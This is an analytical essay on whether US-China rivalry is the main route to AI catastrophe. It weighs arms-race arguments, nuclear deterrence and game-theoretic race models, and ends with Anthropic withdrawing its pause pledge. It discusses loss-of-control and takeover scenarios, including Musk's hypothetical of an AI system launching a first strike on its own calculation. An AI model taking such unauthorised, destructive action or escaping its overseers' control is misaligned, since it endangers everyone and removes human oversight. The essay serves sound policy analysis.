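# Whether military rivalry between states is the main route to an AI catastrophe

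## What the claim says and what it is compared with

Forecasts of disaster from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually involve a system that its makers cannot control. Other writers expect the disaster to come from rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. Some fear that the wrong side will win and rule the rest, others fear a great-power war, and others fear that both sides will hurry so much that nobody makes the technology safe. The term "AI arms race" covers all of these fears, although some of the people who hold them recommend building AI as fast as possible and others recommend slowing it down by agreement.

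In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away people's power over their future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if the harm might reach several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) singles out "existential" catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and permanent dystopia. The choice of definition affects the comparison. A war over Taiwan that killed five million people would be a catastrophe by Chin's definition but not by this report's. A worldwide surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would count here even if it killed few people.

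Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI, not yet built, that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, engineering and military planning. Strategists worry that the first state to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dictate terms to all rivals, including nuclear powers. Ordinary military superiority does not give a state that much power. A country with much better aircraft than Russia's still cannot dictate terms to Russia, because Russia could answer an attack with nuclear missiles. A decisive advantage would require a way to counter those missiles, such as finding and disabling nearly all of them before launch.

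Fear of falling behind can create the threat that each side fears. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an edge from operating "at machine speed". A planner in Beijing could sincerely hold the same view. Each side would then watch the other's laboratories for signs that it was moving first, and could mistake research begun as a precaution for a decision to adopt the weapons.

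### Conquest, war and acceleration

In the conquest version of the claim, the main danger is that a hostile state wins the AI competition and dominates the rest. Marc Andreessen takes this view in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He dismisses fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, abolish jobs or widen inequality. He accepts that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thinks existing law and defensive uses of AI can deal with them. He writes, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He says the Chinese Communist Party regards AI as a tool for controlling China's population and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok.

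Andreessen's remedy is for the United States and the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can", on the model of Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, and according to Fortune (2023) he closed with "We win, they lose". He sees no conflict between speed and control, because he considers it a "category error" to think that a computer program could decide to kill people. He warns of exported surveillance and a displaced way of life, but not of invasion. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes the military version, in which an authoritarian state uses superintelligence to conquer the world. Under the definition above, the Chinese dominance Andreessen describes would count as a catastrophe only if nobody could later undo it.

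In the war version of the claim, the main danger is that competition over AI sets off a great-power war, possibly a nuclear one. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made this claim on Twitter on 4 September 2017, shortly after Vladimir Putin said that the country that leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Musk wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*). He thought North Korea, by comparison, "should be low on our list of concerns" (Firstpost, 2017, *Increase in "competition for artificial intelligence (AI) superiority" may cause WWIII*). He also suggested that one of the countries' AI systems, rather than their leaders, might start the war if it calculated that striking first gave the best chance of victory.

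In *Biggest threat to humanity isn't AI but US-China hostility leading to war*, a 2023 column for the South China Morning Post, the China scholar Peter T. C. Chang of the University of Malaya calls war between the United States and China the real and present danger. He grants that AI could one day become an existential threat, but for now he places a rogue AI that annihilates humankind "in the realms of fiction". He points to the military build-up around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, the breakdown of talks between the two countries' defence ministers, and the automation of nuclear arsenals, which he thinks adds to the risk of an accidental conflict. Much of this could lead to war without AI, and to that extent his subject is hostility between the two countries, with AI as one of several things that make it more dangerous.

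The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the competition itself as the central issue in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. He cites Henry Kissinger's argument, in a 1957 book on nuclear strategy, that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because the risk of Armageddon was so high. Ferguson argues that strategic doctrine and arms control stabilized the Cold War, and that AI now needs both but has neither. He identifies two "barely controlled" races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China.

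Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how a competition in software could lead to nuclear war without any weapon that runs on AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping some missiles and submarines that would survive a first strike, so that it can retaliate. Better collection and processing of data could let an enemy track them. A government that fears losing them has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is.

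In the acceleration version of the claim, rivalry is the main danger because it makes developers hurry and neglect safety, so that AI escapes control. This could happen without a war or a winner. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describe competitive pressures that could lead people to deploy AI in unsafe ways "despite this being in no one's best interest". The chapter on the AI race in their overview includes a calculation that a general might make. Suppose that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10% risk, although it endangers everyone on both sides and elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a loop in laboratories, where faster development leaves less time to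 learn how to control the systems and adds to the competitive pressure, which takes still more effort away from control.

*A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in the Harvard International Review, compares the AI race to the "missile gap". American policymakers of the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in nuclear missiles, so they built more to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. The false belief was enough to drive the build-up, which added to the danger of accident and miscalculation. The essay argues that the same could happen with AI, whoever is actually ahead. Companies and governments that merely believe they are in a race may cut corners on alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems act as their designers and humanity would want. The essay recommends regulation, international conventions and a détente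 with China over AI. Andreessen starts from the same competition but recommends nearly the opposite.

### Routes that need no rivalry

Calling rivalry the *main* route means comparing it with others. The most prominent is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop them. Chin distinguishes a sudden form, in which a single superintelligent system takes over, from a gradual one, in which people hand more and more work to machines until they lose their autonomy. A second route is misuse by a small group. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a poison released by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group make a pandemic. A third is a seizure of power within a state, in which a leader or faction could use AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda on a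 scale that made the regime impossible to remove. All three could happen without a foreign enemy, though having one might make any of them more likely.

Rivalry is therefore hard to place in lists of AI risks. Chin includes it as one of six risks, under the name of geopolitical risk, and classes it as a second-order effect in which the race destabilizes relations between states until almost any event could trigger a war. Hendrycks and colleagues count the AI race as one of four sources of risk. They call it an "environmental/structural" cause, which can contribute to the other sources and often ends in an accident caused by someone else.

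### What "main" can mean

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at "the last step in a causal chain", the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. With an avalanche, they say, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their example from the AI industry is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The last step was the car's failure to brake, but better sensors would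 not have reduced the pressure on the engineers.

"The main route to catastrophe" can mean the final step that most disasters would have in common, or the cause whose removal would prevent most disasters. The same beliefs can give very different answers under these two meanings. The figures below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates. They show how someone who puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% might divide it by final step, and the right-hand column gives the risk that would remain if states were not rivals.

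| Final step of the disaster | Risk, in percentage points | Risk without rivalry between states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 2 | 0 |
| Conquest | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 2 |
| Other causes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 3 |

Rivalry is the final step in war and conquest, which make up 3 of the 10 points, or 30%. By this count, loss of control is the main route, with 60%. But this person also believes that 4 of the 6 points for loss of control depend on the race, because without it developers would have taken the time to make their systems safe. Removing rivalry would then remove 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 of the 10 points, or 70%.

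The difference between 30% and 70% comes entirely from those 4 points. If only 1 point of loss of control depended on the race, removing rivalry would prevent 40%. Someone who agrees with Andreessen that AI cannot escape control would enter zero in that row, and the two ways of counting would then give the same answer. The acceleration version can be true only if we count by removal, because every disaster it describes ends in loss of control. Musk's example of an AI that launches a first strike is hard to classify by final step because it is both a war and a loss of control. It is easier to classify by removal, since without a rival nobody would have had much reason to put that system in charge of weapons.

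Shares of this kind need not add up to 100%. In the invented example, a perfect method of controlling AI would remove all 6 points of loss of control and so prevent 60% of the disasters, while an end to rivalry would prevent 70%. These add up to 130% because 4 of the points require both a race and a control problem, so solving either would prevent them. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table while one calls rivalry the main danger and the other the control problem. The philosopher Toby Ord also treats conflict as a contributing cause. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates that great-power wars "effectively" add more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century.

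Counting by removal also has a weakness, because the answer depends on how the rivalry ends. If one government absorbed all the others, there would be no rivalry between states, but the result might be the permanent tyranny that the definition of catastrophe includes. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that nothing like this replaces rivalry.

It also assumes that rivalry between *states* is what makes the developers hurry. If Washington and Beijing settled their differences tomorrow, that would end only one of Ferguson's two races, because the American companies would still be competing with one another for customers and investors. An accident that this commercial race would have caused anyway belongs among the 2 points of loss-of-control risk that remain. How many of the other 4 points can be attributed to state rivalry depends on how much of the developers' present speed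 comes from governments' fear of each other.

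## Aschenbrenner's argument that a rival with superintelligence could conquer

A government has good reason to fear a rival's AI programme if the winner of the competition could conquer the loser. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that it could in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay of June 2024. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

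1. AI systems will take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence will do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and will compress decades of military research into a few years.
3. The state that leads will gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
4. An authoritarian state with that advantage could conquer other countries and make its rule at home permanent, and nobody should count on its restraint.
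5. The United States and its allies must therefore get there first and keep a comfortable lead.

The forecasts about technology have some support. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, because AI agents that write code are now crucial to engineering new models. They also mention sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow everything down. Aschenbrenner is less certain about China's intentions, which he admits he does not know. He argues from the government's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, its designs on Taiwan, and the temptation that the power of superintelligence would bring to anyone.

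### The Gulf War and the value of a lead

In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had in 1991.

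He also thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, but the same arithmetic does not support that. Two months at this pace are worth 20 months of ordinary progress, and an army whose equipment is 20 months out of date is far from helpless. His claim relies on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. A few months could then separate AI that is roughly as able as people from AI that is far beyond them, and the leading country might win without building a new army. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking that shuts down the rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official, and biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Such a victory depends on a few new weapons working on first use.

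Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state invade a nuclear power. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a minuscule economy but can still deter an American invasion. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

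### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", and to shoot down missiles in flight. Better sensors would locate mobile land-based missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

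Submarines are slow to replace, which helps Aschenbrenner's argument. Navies expect a missile submarine to serve for about 40 years. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster, the first ten years of that service would see as much progress as a century at the current pace.

Fearon thinks the attacker could still never be confident of success. A first strike would have to hit submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment, and each hit would depend on sensors, missiles and crews all working. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Otherwise at least one would survive, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance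 against each.

This calculation treats the ten attacks as independent, and they might not be. A sensor that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at once. Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer, because nobody can rehearse destroying a rival's whole arsenal. The attacker would have to trust simulations based on assumptions that have never been checked in a real attack. A leader would be risking the country's cities on a probability that nobody could verify, even if a very capable AI had calculated it.

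The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which discusses sensor fusion, the combining of data from many sensors to locate and track objects. Geist argues that tracking a whole nuclear force this way may take too much computation even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. Commanders could choose routes by tossing a coin, and no intelligence could predict the result from the information available to it. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow. He recommends protecting nuclear command systems from hacking by isolating them much more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. A successful hack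 would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that missile defence can work, because the defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. At that rate, three out of 300 would still get through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. Superintelligence might do better than 99%, but Fearon expects the other side to respond with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, and ways of delivering a bomb that bypass missile defences. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A state could also hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's cities in advance. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders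 despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

This argument depends on how much time the defender has. A navy could randomise its patrols within weeks, but developing a new torpedo takes years, and Aschenbrenner's quickest scenario allows only months. On conventional missiles, Fearon grants that delays could matter and that the defender would benefit from time to adjust. A sudden jump in AI capability would therefore be more dangerous than his general argument suggests.

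Fearon refuses to debate the case of an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against it. He concedes that an AI able to brainwash a country's generals would defeat deterrence, along with much else. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They write that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to Fearon's confidence, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner, who says it "seems likely" that the advantage from superintelligence would be enough to take out a nuclear deterrent. I think Fearon has the stronger argument about the methods that anyone has described.

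If he is right, the conquest version of the claim is much weaker. A country that led in AI could still overrun one that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. It might also win a contest over territory that mattered more to it than to its nuclear-armed opponent. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

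His argument strengthens the war version, however. Several of his countermeasures would make the world more dangerous, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that take no orders after launch so that an enemy can't hijack the signal. A government that feared for its leaders' lives might automate the decision to retaliate, and Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also point out that the early escalation Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe could happen even if no first strike could actually succeed.

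### Whether a lead would last

A state also has to keep its lead long enough to use it. Aschenbrenner says that American laboratories are so badly protected that China could easily steal their methods or finished models, which is why he wants to lock the laboratories down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), doubt that companies can manage this soon. They cite a five-level security scale. A developer at the highest level can hold off the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state, but most observers put AI companies at level two or three. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without paying to train it. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a leading model that is on sale to the public.

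They also doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it would dominate one at level 29, and a rival that keeps stealing or copying will rarely fall 15 levels behind. But theft does not close every gap, since a stolen model needs chips to run on, and a leader with far more chips could run far more copies. An intelligence explosion behind good security could also open a large gap before anyone had time to steal anything.

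Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through engineering, production and training before it can win a battle. These delays give the rival time to respond, though they don't in themselves shorten the lead, because the rival faces them too. If one state reaches superintelligence six months before another and each then needs two years to build the weapons, the leader has its weapons in month 24 and the rival in month 30, so the lead is still six months. But the rival has had up to 24 months of warning in which to disperse its missiles, steal the designs or sabotage the factories. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories and shorten this period, and hacking would need no factories.

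### Whether a decisive lead is a reason to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive, and assume that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that if China also believed a lead would be decisive, it would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project's data centres rather than let it finish.

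Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States could race without this risk. China might fail to grasp the significance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

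This last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it has time to slow down, for example by stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. With a lead of two months, he says, it would have no margin. But a longer lead gives China more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger and would offer China a deal once American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons. China would have to trust a promise that it could no longer enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

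If superintelligence would give one state a decisive lead, the danger of losing control of the AI is also greater. An AI that could overpower any army could overpower its owner's army too. According to Katzke and Futerman, one state could get that far ahead only if capabilities rose extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who believes in the decisive lead should think the risk higher than someone who doesn't.

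Both pairs of critics model the choice as a game in which two states each race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states. The values can be compared only within a column, and I calculated the last row from the figures above it.

| Outcome for one state | The racers' view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
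| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding back pays if the chance that the rival does too is above | never | never | 11% |

The racers' column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because it risks catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because it may never bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman's column is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in nine.

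In the middle column, a state that races loses nothing if its rival holds back and gains a point if its rival races, so even slight doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, and argue that cooperation brings further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same. The 11% threshold in the last column comes largely from the 10. Someone who thinks a race might kill everyone can defend a number like that, but a government that thinks its own scientists have the problem under control will choose a lower one.

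### A rival that races anyway

The best argument for racing is that a rival may race whatever one does. Katzke and Futerman show how strong this argument can be with a choice like the one Hendrycks and colleagues gave their general, but with much closer odds. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about national survival will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk.

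The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If China's project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, an American decision to stop would leave a 2% risk of extinction (10% of 20%) instead of 10%. The comparison depends on how much worse extinction is than conquest. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test setting fire to the atmosphere.

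Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no government can be certain its rival will race no matter what, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race too. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain. In 2025, they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

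But enough doubt about a rival to push the odds below the threshold will make a state race, even if it isn't certain. How much doubt there is depends on whether each side can check on the other. Aschenbrenner thinks cheating would be too tempting. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. Cheating on an AI agreement would gain a state far more if a few months' head start is decisive.

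Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need data centres that satellites could see. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but think that superintelligence would. Vaynman and Volpe, however, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, because inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. Their doubts seem better founded to me as long as private companies build the most capable models for commercial use, since satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a better office assistant or something much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman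 also admit that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

### If the friendly side wins

Aschenbrenner's description of a dictator with superintelligence would fit a dictator of almost any nationality. In his account, robot police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems would check every citizen for signs of disloyalty, so neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. He says anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, and he hopes Americans could rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of their constitution.

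Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would be enough. If superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over every other state, it also gives the few people who control it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier. The group in control might be one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A race increases the risk of a coup because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without the public scrutiny that might keep its leaders in check. Fearon makes a similar point about the most extreme forecasts, writing that if AI conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

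Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia, provided the United States stayed liberal and democratic. Unlike a one-party state, a democracy would start with courts, elections and a free press that could resist a seizure of power. That is a reason to prefer an American victory, but only as long as those institutions can still overrule whoever controls the AI. If they could not, and nobody could later remove the people in charge, an American victory would be a catastrophe by the same definition as a Chinese one.

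## A mathematical model of how racing reduces safety

In the acceleration version of the claim, competition makes developers careless as well as fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models how much safety a team would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. The model is a few pages long, and most later models of AI races change one or more of its assumptions.

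### Two teams that know each other's strength

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

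A team gets 1 point if it builds a successful AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for "enmity". Every team gets 0 if the winner causes a disaster. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to accept a safety level just below *s* − *D*, so it compares two expected payoffs:

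- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking the better option is therefore *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team.

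With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to a certain utility of zero. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader wins in both cases, but the follower still makes the outcome more dangerous, because the leader has to keep its safety level low enough to make overtaking unattractive.

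In the model, safety falls when the lead shrinks or the enmity between teams grows, and a race can be very dangerous even though every team wants to avoid a disaster. These results are more useful than the 80% figure, which is not a forecast, since nobody can measure a laboratory's lead in the same units as its precautions.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, which always makes the race safer. The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give when the maximum is 1.

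| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in the model mainly because it narrows the average gap between the top two. With two teams, that gap is a third of the range of possible capability, but with five it is a sixth. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

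In the model, racing is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is just ahead of a rival can't take many precautions without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that developers publish test scores for each new model.

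Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified the result about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing to adopt a dangerous military technology. They added a measure of how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. According to Emery-Xu, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky on balance than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

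In the 2013 model, the competitor with even the smallest lead wins outright, so the race is as decisive as it can be. If Fearon is right that a lead in AI would not let a state disarm a nuclear power, the race between nuclear powers is less decisive than Aschenbrenner believes, and so probably less dangerous. But a government that wrongly believed a lead would be decisive would still cut safety as if the belief were true.

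Mistakes about the rival have a similar effect. Trager and his co-authors point out that a state that overestimates its competitor may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The "missile gap" was an overestimate of this kind. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, a leader that thought its lead was 0.1 when it was 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%.

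In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when a state that is behind would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, it may not hold back. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the loser's carelessness can also add to the danger. The 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions, so it is too optimistic about a race in which a laboratory in second place can also lose control of its AI.

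### Rivals that can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own fixed rate. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, but once one does, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

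Suppose, for illustration, that safety research advances at half of top speed. A firm that races raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 30%, and the yearly disaster rate beyond the safety line is constant. The model then has two thresholds:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by half of 40 − 30, or 5 percentage points a year. When the disaster rate is below 5% a year, the growth is worth more to them than the safety, and an agreement to pace will not hold.
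- If a leader paces while its rival races regardless, it gives up half of 40, or 20 points of growth a year. Racing can therefore persist until the disaster rate reaches 20% a year.

Between 5% and 20%, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms race if each expects the other to race, and both pace if each expects the other to match its restraint. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

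In this example, two firms that care only about their own profits would not slow down for a 3% annual risk of ruin. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also considered everyone else's losses would find pacing easier. They write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information to Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay, the more tempting this is, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before release. The two results differ because the competitors use information differently. In the 2013 model, a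 leader learns how few precautions it can take without losing its lead, and it can't change its mind later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so they can use the same knowledge to catch a rival that breaks its word. This seems closer to the truth for developers who release several AI models a year.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and works out how severe the dangers must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. The answer depends on which state is ahead. The leading state can pause while it has the advantage, but the state behind is tempted to skip safety precautions to catch up.

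### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the problem in similar terms in 2026. It had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment because of a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

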